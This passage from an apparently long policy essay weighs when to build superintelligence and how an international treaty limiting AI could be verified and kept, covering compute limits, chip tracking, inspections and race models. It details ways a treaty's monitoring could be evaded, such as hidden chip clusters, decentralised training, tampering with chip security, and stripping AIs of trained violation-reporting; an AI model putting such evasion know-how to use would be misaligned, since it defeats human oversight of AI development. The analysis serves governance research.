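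His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that building it kills everyone. Building it immediately then increases average life expectancy, compared with never building it, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below a third.

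A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. From the equations in the paper's appendix, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes a little over nine years. If research halves the risk every year, it is better to wait until the risk is 3.4%, which takes just under four years.

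The first of these results means accepting nearly a one in five chance that everyone dies. It assumes that only people alive now count and that every extra year of life is equally valuable. In further models, Bostrom gives less weight to years in the distant future or assumes that people dislike gambling with their lives, and both changes favour longer waits. Someone who is old or very ill has much less reason to wait than someone who is young and healthy.

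Counting the lives of future generations would change the answer far more. Extinction would then be a vastly greater loss than a delay of a few decades, and it could be worth waiting a long time for a small reduction in risk. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that the paper leaves this perspective out and that other important factors matter too. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown which policy is best. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries, among other things, that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. So someone concerned about people alive today, including himself, can still conclude that speed is the greater danger.

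Aguirre accepts that slower medical progress would be a real loss, but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if the world waited until it could build superintelligence safely. This is a good argument for waiting five years, but a weaker one for waiting thirty, because the number of people who would die in that time equals more than a fifth of today's population.

The economic costs are harder to estimate. MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead in AI. But companies have not yet made full use of the models they have. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth, even if nobody trained larger ones. MIRI's draft would let people keep using such models, so the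 economic loss would be smaller than if governments shut AI down.

An agreement that allowed AGI but not superintelligence would keep more of the benefits than MIRI's would. It might also lower the risk of dying during the wait for superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence could carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He says AI short of superintelligence might produce the necessary treatments, but expects clinical trials to slow any fall in death rates. This is perhaps the best argument for trying to have AGI without superintelligence, provided the AGI doesn't lead to superintelligence anyway.

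A badly designed halt could also make things worse. If governments banned large training runs but research and chip production continued, developers could make an unusually large leap once the ban ended. MIRI's research restrictions are partly meant to guard against this. If governments exempted national security, the most advanced work might move into military programmes, where outsiders would know less about it.

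### What could still go wrong if AGI were legal

An agreement that permitted AGI could still prevent the most obvious accident, in which one enormous training run produces superintelligence, though other routes would be harder to block. Governments could limit training compute to about the amount that produced the first AGI, and lower the limit as methods improved.

A training limit does not cover tools or better software added around a finished model, so owners could keep improving a legal AGI without exceeding the limit. Governments could license particular versions and require new tests after every significant change. But customers write much of this software themselves, and the tests would have to measure abilities above human level, which nobody has good tests for.

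Copies would be another problem, especially if somebody stole or published the AGI. Stored at one byte per parameter, an AGI with 10¹² parameters would just fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored. Those chips could run nearly 800 copies at 10 tokens a second each at full speed, or between 40 and about 240 at the 5% to 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for running models. A few hundred AGIs are not a superintelligence, but they could form a research team that no inspector knew about. If AGIs with many different owners became superintelligent by trading with one another, each owner might still be within the limits.

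Laws against dangerous AI research would also be harder to enforce if AGI existed. Scher and colleagues rely partly on how few people can do such research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people, but an AGI that could do their work could run wherever there were enough chips. It could also help search for a new method that needs so little compute that every compute limit would be useless.

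Aguirre thinks it would be wise to forbid AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. A treaty might go further and permit only AGIs that are poor at AI research. These AGIs could do office work, teach or assist doctors without being able to design their successors. But Chan and colleagues expect AI to master AI research before most other jobs, so the first AGI would probably have this skill. Developers would have to leave it out on purpose, and it is unclear how they could do that without also making the AGI bad at programming, which is much of what their customers pay for.

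## How compliance could be verified

Governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI if they can't tell whether their rivals are complying. Whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on verification, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a summary by the think tank IAPS of a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025).

MIRI's draft treaty has a detailed plan for verifying compliance. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, gather them into monitored sites, find out what their owners use them for, and look for forbidden research. National authorities would do most of the searching in their own countries, and the treaty's technical body would coordinate them. The United States and China would each also run their own checks, since neither is likely to take the other's word.

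### What 16 chips can do

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. Scher and colleagues' estimates are half as long because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

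The table makes the same calculation for larger clusters, and for Aguirre's higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |

Monthly inspections would be frequent enough to catch someone training a banned model on 16 chips, because the run would take years. They would not work for a site with 100,000 chips, which could finish the same run in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to watch it continuously or make sure it is switched off. Clusters of about 1,000 chips may be the hardest to police, since they can break MIRI's limit in a little over three weeks and are much harder to find than larger sites.

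Aguirre's limit would be far easier to enforce at first. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take 63 years to exceed it, so inspectors could concentrate on very large sites. They would have to check smaller sites as governments lowered the limit to account for better training methods.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Owners would have to report every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and investigators would compare their reports with manufacturers' sales records. Scher and colleagues' plan would put clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The plan allows two years for the rest, although their treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and declare everything.

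Some owners would not report their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off 10 megawatts of heat, so it usually needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and they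 acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have similar limits. Only about 335 to 1,325 known data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all. They could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power and might conceal a data centre. But a cluster of 100 H100s would be hard to find this way, because it draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

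Sales records work at any size, but they show who bought the chips, not necessarily where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, while its survey of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Further work could identify many of the remaining owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025.

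A million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power and would be very hard to hide. But the same chips could be split among a hundred sites of 10,000, each able to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide a site of that size or even, with difficulty, one of 100,000 chips.

Hiding a site also requires people who could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a government that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could report it. For sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips, the search depends mostly on sales records and on people reporting what they know. Both can work, but neither can give one government much confidence that another has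 declared everything.

### Tracking new chips and gathering them together

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

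The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for inspecting chip factories. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, so inspectors would also need serial numbers, inventories and spot checks. None of this requires new technology, but governments would have to set up an inspectorate and secure access to factories in rival countries. Taiwan's status complicates this, although Taiwan already allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

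Thieves could still steal chips in transit, and small thefts matter more as the number of chips needed to pose a danger falls. A secret chip factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build one for leading AI chips today, and that even a factory for simpler chips would be easier to find than a small data centre. Software that reports a chip's location would help against ordinary smugglers, but owners could refuse to install it, and a government could probably defeat it.

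Most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. The draft requires notice of every transfer and counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Gathering chips also makes them easier to switch off in an emergency.

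Chips that someone hid before the agreement would remain outside this system. If tracking worked perfectly, nobody could add to the hidden stock, and most of it would wear out or become obsolete within several years. But it might become more dangerous in the meantime. If training methods improved threefold a year, then five years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do what 243,000 can do today. An effective ban on research would slow this down, so finding the old chips would be less urgent if forbidden research could be reliably detected.

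### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to train a model across many small clusters, each of which looked legal. One hundred clusters of 16 H100s (1,600 chips in total) would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if they worked together as efficiently as chips in a single building.

Chips spread across several sites would be slower in practice, because chips exchange a lot of data during training and ordinary internet connections carry much less than the cables in a data centre. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, and restricts research into better ways of training across sites. These rules would make it illegal to evade the limits by spreading chips out, but they wouldn't help anyone detect it. Baker and colleagues report that developers are getting better at decentralised training, which makes satellite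 searches and inspections of suspicious buildings less effective.

Tracking chips from the factory would help investigators notice one buyer acquiring many small lots. Systems that monitor AI chips would not detect a developer who used thousands of ordinary consumer computers instead. Baker and colleagues expect that such a network would involve many accomplices, any of whom might report it. This is plausible for a network of volunteers, but less so for one company that owns all the computers.

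### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them to train a prohibited model. The table lists the main methods that Baker and colleagues discuss.

| Method | What inspectors learn | State of the method | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Who and what enters the site, and whether anyone has tampered with the equipment | Nuclear inspectors use both routinely | What the chips are computing |
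| Security features inside chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Early versions exist, but are probably hackable | Work that an owner hides by defeating the security |
| Devices that record network traffic | What data the chips exchange | Needs new devices and analysis | Traffic that the devices cannot reach or decrypt |
| Power and other physical sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Needs better analysis and many sensors | Small amounts of undeclared work |
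| Re-running declared work | Whether the owner's account is true | Researchers have partial solutions | Records that an owner has faked skilfully |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | What staff know about secret work | Available now | Projects with few or very loyal staff |

Several of these methods would work together. A site's owner would declare each job and give inspectors the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The inspectors would choose some stages at random and re-run them on chips they trusted. If the results matched the saved copies, they would use the power readings to estimate how much computing the whole site had done. Any computing that the declared jobs did not explain might be a secret training run.

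The estimate would have to be very accurate at a large site. Suppose inspectors could account for 99% of the work done by 100,000 H100s. The missing 1% would equal the output of 1,000 chips, which is more than 60 times what MIRI would allow outside monitored sites and enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these external measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

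Chips that recorded their own activity could be more precise, but owners have strong reasons to tamper with them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already made, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security able to resist covert tampering by governments would take two to five years to develop.

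Progress since then has been partial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that on-chip meters, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, and privacy-preserving checks still fall short of the standard governments would need. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still have to analyse these records, and the method does not address undeclared clusters.

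Governments can stop prohibited training before these tools are ready. MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, and inspectors can check fairly easily that a building has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten partly rely on this option when they argue that known sites are a manageable problem. But shutdowns could be very expensive, because owners would have to stop legal work too if verification tools were poor.

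### Telling the running of a model from its training

MIRI's draft allows people to run existing models but restricts training, so inspectors need to tell the two apart. With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a model did. Inspectors could therefore replace a site's fast cables with ones too slow for training but fast enough to run models. Patterns in power use might also distinguish the two, but Baker and colleagues consider these too coarse to show exactly what kind of training or use is occurring.

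The distinction between training and ordinary use is also becoming less clear. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generate, and if they discard most of it, generating the text can take far more computing than the training. A developer could generate the text at a site with slow cables, where the work would look like ordinary use, then train on a much smaller hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to examine what the permitted models were producing and where the text went.

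They would have to do this anyway if the model could do AI research. AI companies already monitor their services for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete that monitoring is. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing AI is not helping to create one.

### Checking for forbidden research

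Restricted research may need only a few people and some ordinary computers, so inspectors would mostly have to watch people. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and told them what was forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, check where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

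Interviews and auditors are old methods that governments could start using quickly. An AI treaty would also leave many well-paid specialists without a job, and a few might be tempted to join a secret project. Governments could pay them to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge.

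Whistleblowers would be most useful against large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 287 members, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, would have a 94% chance of being exposed that year. One with ten members would have a 10% chance. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. MIRI's draft includes anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families to encourage reporting.

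Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. An unapproved technique in the code submitted for a training run would suggest that somebody had broken the rules, and so might a model that was unexpectedly capable for the amount of computing used to train it. These checks would catch careless researchers and give some warning that methods were improving, but a secret project would not submit its code.

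Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary hardware could escape notice. If Byrnes is right that such a method could lead to superintelligence, this is the most serious gap in their plan. Automation would make secret projects even harder to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that human informants become less useful as AI takes over engineering work, although people would probably still run the organisation and maintain its buildings. They suggest that developers could be required to train AIs that do engineering work to report violations, but somebody could remove that training before starting a secret project.

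### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector who can see everything a data centre does could also steal information from it. A model's parameters and training methods may be worth billions of dollars, customers' data may be private, and a military site may hold secrets unrelated to AI. Even governments that intended to keep the agreement could therefore refuse inspections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal check as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

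One remedy is a computer that both sides control. The inspectors would supply and guard its chips so that they could trust its results, and the owner would control everything that left the room housing it so that the inspectors could not take the model. The owner would load the secret model and data, the inspectors would run their tests, and only a pass or fail would come out. That verdict is one bit of information, far too little to reveal a model with 10¹² parameters, which takes up 8 trillion bits at one byte per parameter.

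Confidential computing is a cheaper version of the same idea, in which the chip keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. But the method relies on the same security features that skilled attackers have often broken. The pilot was also between cooperative partners, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work between rival governments.

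Inspectors' own equipment might contain spying devices too. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, published designs, take apart a random sample of the equipment, and keep all of it off the internet. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. That may well be right, but until the tools have survived serious attempts to break them, governments would be trusting equipment that a rival has strong reasons to attack.

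For sensitive sites, MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This might make the treaty acceptable to armed forces, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably use a military site. The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A French company that wanted approval for a medium-sized training run would have to open its code and data to inspection, and information about the run would go to the two countries with its strongest competitors.

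### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time that a party would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. Others can prevent it from succeeding only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose training a superintelligence takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and a government starts the run on a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s. The run would take about 231 days, which is the government's breakout time. If a rival's intelligence agency noticed the run after four months and confirmed it within another week, the rest of the world would have a little over three months to stop it. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third, the run would take 77 days and finish before the agency noticed it.

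Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, so nobody can calculate the real breakout time. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would break MIRI's treaty but probably would not produce a superintelligence, since companies have already trained many models with more computing than that. A violator might also spend months preparing and go through several failed runs.

MIRI's procedure for resolving suspicions is fast by the standards of arms control. A country has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council then orders an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Other countries might reasonably treat a veto as evidence of guilt, but they would still have no proof while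 the training run continued.

A government might also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors from its declared sites. Everyone would know at once, but the government would already have its chips in working data centres. With 1 million H100s it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout time to a decade or more. They prefer to let people keep using AI and to rely on monitoring, possible limits on chip production, and other countries' willingness to act quickly.

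An agreement that permitted AGI would probably have a much shorter breakout time than MIRI's, because a violator would already have an AGI and could use many copies of it for AI research. In the earlier example of a workforce that made research ten times as fast, a thousandfold improvement in software took between three and eleven months and required no new chips. If that improvement were enough to reach superintelligence, inspectors who counted chips and watched for large training runs could miss most of the breakout. They would have to notice that AGIs permitted to do ordinary work had switched to AI research.

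## Whether states would join and keep an agreement

Governments might be able to verify an agreement and still not want one. The usual objection is that no country will hold back from superintelligence while a rival might build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That year, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner also urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. Whether such advice makes sense depends mostly on what would happen to a country that built superintelligence alone, or at least on what governments believe would happen.

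### What a lone builder could expect

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the argument for racing, then disputes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building superintelligence whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If a country could expect to control its superintelligence, the race might well be a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, being the only one with a superintelligence it controls at 4, and losing control of a superintelligence at −10. These numbers are invented, and only serve to show how the reasoning works. If p is the probability of losing control, building while the other side holds back is worth

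4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

This is less than 3 once p exceeds 1 in 14, or about 7%. Neither government then wants to build as long as it trusts the other not to, but at lower values of p each is tempted to cheat.

The threshold depends on how much restraint is worth. If an agreement let countries keep AGI and most of its economic benefits, restraint might be worth 3.5, and the threshold would fall to 1 in 28. If they had to give up AGI as well, restraint might be worth only 2, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 7. Governments might therefore be more willing to join an agreement that permits AGI than one that stops development before AGI, although legal AGI would also make cheating faster and harder to detect.

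Expert estimates of the danger fall on both sides of 7%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. But these estimates cover AI in general, and a hurried national project would probably be riskier. They also come from researchers and executives, but governments would make the decision.

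### When the other side might cheat

The calculation changes if a government thinks its rival is already building superintelligence. Suppose that coming second to a rival that controls its superintelligence is worth 0, and that two countries in a race are equally likely to win. Holding back is worth −10p, since everyone suffers if the rival loses control. Racing is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p, which is better for any p below 1. So a government that was certain its rival was building superintelligence would race however dangerous it thought the technology was, provided that racing did not add to the danger.

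A race would probably add to the danger, because both sides would have less time for safety work. If a lone builder had a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would be worth −1, and racing would be worse only if it raised that chance above 25%.

Usually a government would be unsure what its rival was doing. With the same invented values, and if a race is no riskier than a lone project, restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival is also holding back exceeds

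(2 − 2p) / (1 + 12p)

The more dangerous superintelligence seems, the less a government has to trust its rival before joining an agreement. At a 10% risk of losing control, it would have to be 82% confident that the rival would keep the agreement. The confidence needed falls to 47% at a 20% risk and to 30% at a 30% risk.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice as long as the chance that the other country will also hold back is above 1 in 9. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. This follows from their numbers, but it depends on governments seeing very little benefit in winning.

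They also give an example in which a government would build superintelligence. In the example, American leaders believe that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building halves the chance of an outcome that bad. The leaders would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

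If superintelligence can arise by accident, each government has to trust not only its rival's intentions but also its ability to control its own companies. Suppose two countries keep an agreement in good faith, but each has a 2% chance every year that one of its companies creates a superintelligence unintentionally. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one accident is 55%. Goodwill alone would not lower that chance, although the two governments could help each other enforce the rules.

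### What the formal models add

Roussel and colleagues model two countries, a leader and a laggard, that each choose whether to pause or race. A country that races gets ahead faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. They express the harm from losing control, C, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a C of 2 means the harm is twice as large as the benefit.

The table shows how high C must be, by their formulas, before a country prefers to pause. In the first three rows, the countries are evenly matched. In the last two, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. In every row except the third, the loser of the race gets nothing.

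| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, with a winner's advantage of 70% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader | Any | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If C is 2, two evenly matched countries face a trust problem, because each will pause if it expects the other to. If one has a large lead, it will pause whatever the other does, but the one behind will keep racing because it sees a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". This result suggests an agreement may be easier to keep when neither country is far behind, although evenly matched countries are also more tempted to race if C is low.

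Even when both countries in the model pause, one of them eventually wins safely. The pause is therefore temporary, closer to Bostrom's proposal than to a lasting limit at AGI. The model also includes only two countries, each of which chooses once, and the researchers expect that more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar result with fewer variables. If winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating makes sense only for a country that thinks it has at least a 74% chance of winning. The 74% follows if cooperation is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, since 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.74 is about 1. If a government gave losing a negative value because it meant subjugation, it would need even better odds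 to risk a race, but it would also have more to fear from a rival that cheated.

In these models, self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but the models can't establish which values governments actually hold. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Rendall and colleagues, however, think the current American administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intend. Polls in which most Americans worry about AI also don't establish what a president would do if advisers said that China was six months behind.

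### Why competition might defeat an agreement

Genewein and colleagues draw on an idea that one of them, Allan Dafoe, calls military–economic adaptationism. Countries that adopt powerful technologies become richer and stronger, and those that refuse lose influence or have to adopt them too. A technology can therefore spread even if most people would rather not have it. Strict rules in one country might also move AI development to countries with laxer ones.

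*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this pressure is stronger for AI than it was for earlier weapons. Armies that gave up chemical or biological weapons could use conventional ones for most purposes, but AI has no such substitute. Its military and economic uses also overlap, so if governments agreed not to compete in one area, competition in the other would still drive development.

The argument works better against a ban on advanced AI in general than against a ban on superintelligence alone. An agreement that permitted AGI would leave armies and companies with a very useful substitute. Also, a superintelligence that nobody controlled would not strengthen the army that built it. But a government that expected to keep control would still see superintelligence as a large advantage over rivals that had only AGI.

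Arms control is rare even when an arms race is expensive for everyone. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute this to the difficulty of inspecting a country thoroughly enough to establish trust without exposing its other military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that control is easiest when inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet widely used in a country's other activities.

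AI in general does badly on both counts. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence does well, because a project to build it would need unusually large data centres and nobody depends on the result yet. Their view is reasonable for a project that starts from scratch, but less convincing if a company can turn a legal AGI into superintelligence by improving its software in the data centres that already serve customers. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder.

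An agreement between the United States and China would also leave out everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most were surely nowhere near success, but more countries will be able to try as the resources needed fall.

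If several countries are able to build a superintelligence, the most optimistic of them could decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose there are ten such countries, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it can build one safely. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%, and one country's mistake is enough even if the other nine are right about the danger.

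Government decisions are also shaped by groups with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party that faces an election every four years may favour policies with quick benefits, even if they are bad for the country in the long run. Companies lobby too, and an AI company may gain a great deal if its government believes there is a race.

### Why an agreement might hold

The United States and China matter most at first because they have most of the leading AI developers. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both could attract nearly all other countries. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten sanctions against those that refused to join. Two governments can also negotiate and change the rules faster than 190 can.

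A coalition that controlled exports of advanced chips could make rival projects in other countries slow and expensive. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for these chips. Miotti also warns that this power may last only a few years, as such projects come to need fewer resources.

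The best reason to expect cooperation is that the danger is shared. A country that built nuclear weapons before its rivals did not risk being destroyed by the weapons' own decisions, but the builder of a superintelligence might be among its first victims. The British politician Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, argues that no nation has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. This is true, but governments must also believe that losing control is likely. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction.

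China may be less determined to race than American advocates of racing assume. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a race. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than state policy, but the Chinese government could easily adopt it, especially if it thought the Americans were racing.

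States might find it easier to cooperate on safety than to agree on a limit. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries would have a similar interest in sharing ways to align AI, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its AI.

But shared safety research could weaken an agreement not to build before it makes the risk so small that no agreement is needed. In the first example, restraint was the better choice because the risk of losing control was above 7%. If the research lowered that risk from 10% to 5%, each government would again be tempted to build alone, even though there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe.

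### Sanctions, sabotage and deterrence

Punishment can deter a government that is not afraid of losing control. Suppose other countries stop a cheating country if they catch it in time, and sanctions then leave it with a payoff of 1. If there is no risk of losing control and d is the probability of getting caught, cheating is worth 4 − 3d, which is less than the value of restraint, 3, once d exceeds one third. With a 5% risk of losing control, a 13% chance of getting caught would be enough, so the more a government fears losing control, the less likely it needs to be that cheating is caught.

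The calculation assumes that others are able and willing to stop the project within its breakout time. The threat of punishment usually makes countries keep their agreements because they have to deal with one another again, but a country that completed a controlled superintelligence might no longer care about being punished.

Scher and colleagues propose export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions, and would let the coalition disrupt a project if these failed. Such measures might work against a small country that needed imported chips, but they would work less well against the United States or China, whose trading partners would suffer too. Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement would hardly be necessary, since rational governments would see that a race endangers them all. But they also quote Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data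 centre by airstrike.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that does not need a treaty. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because they expect devastating retaliation.

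The analogy is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, when its opponents can only guess how close it is. They could act too late to stop it, or so early that they attack a company that was only improving a chatbot. Legal AGI would make this judgement harder, because the same data centre might be used for customer services and for research on a successor on the same day.

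Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either superpower would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Damaging a data centre delays a project, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the proposal is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A government might still risk war if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift.

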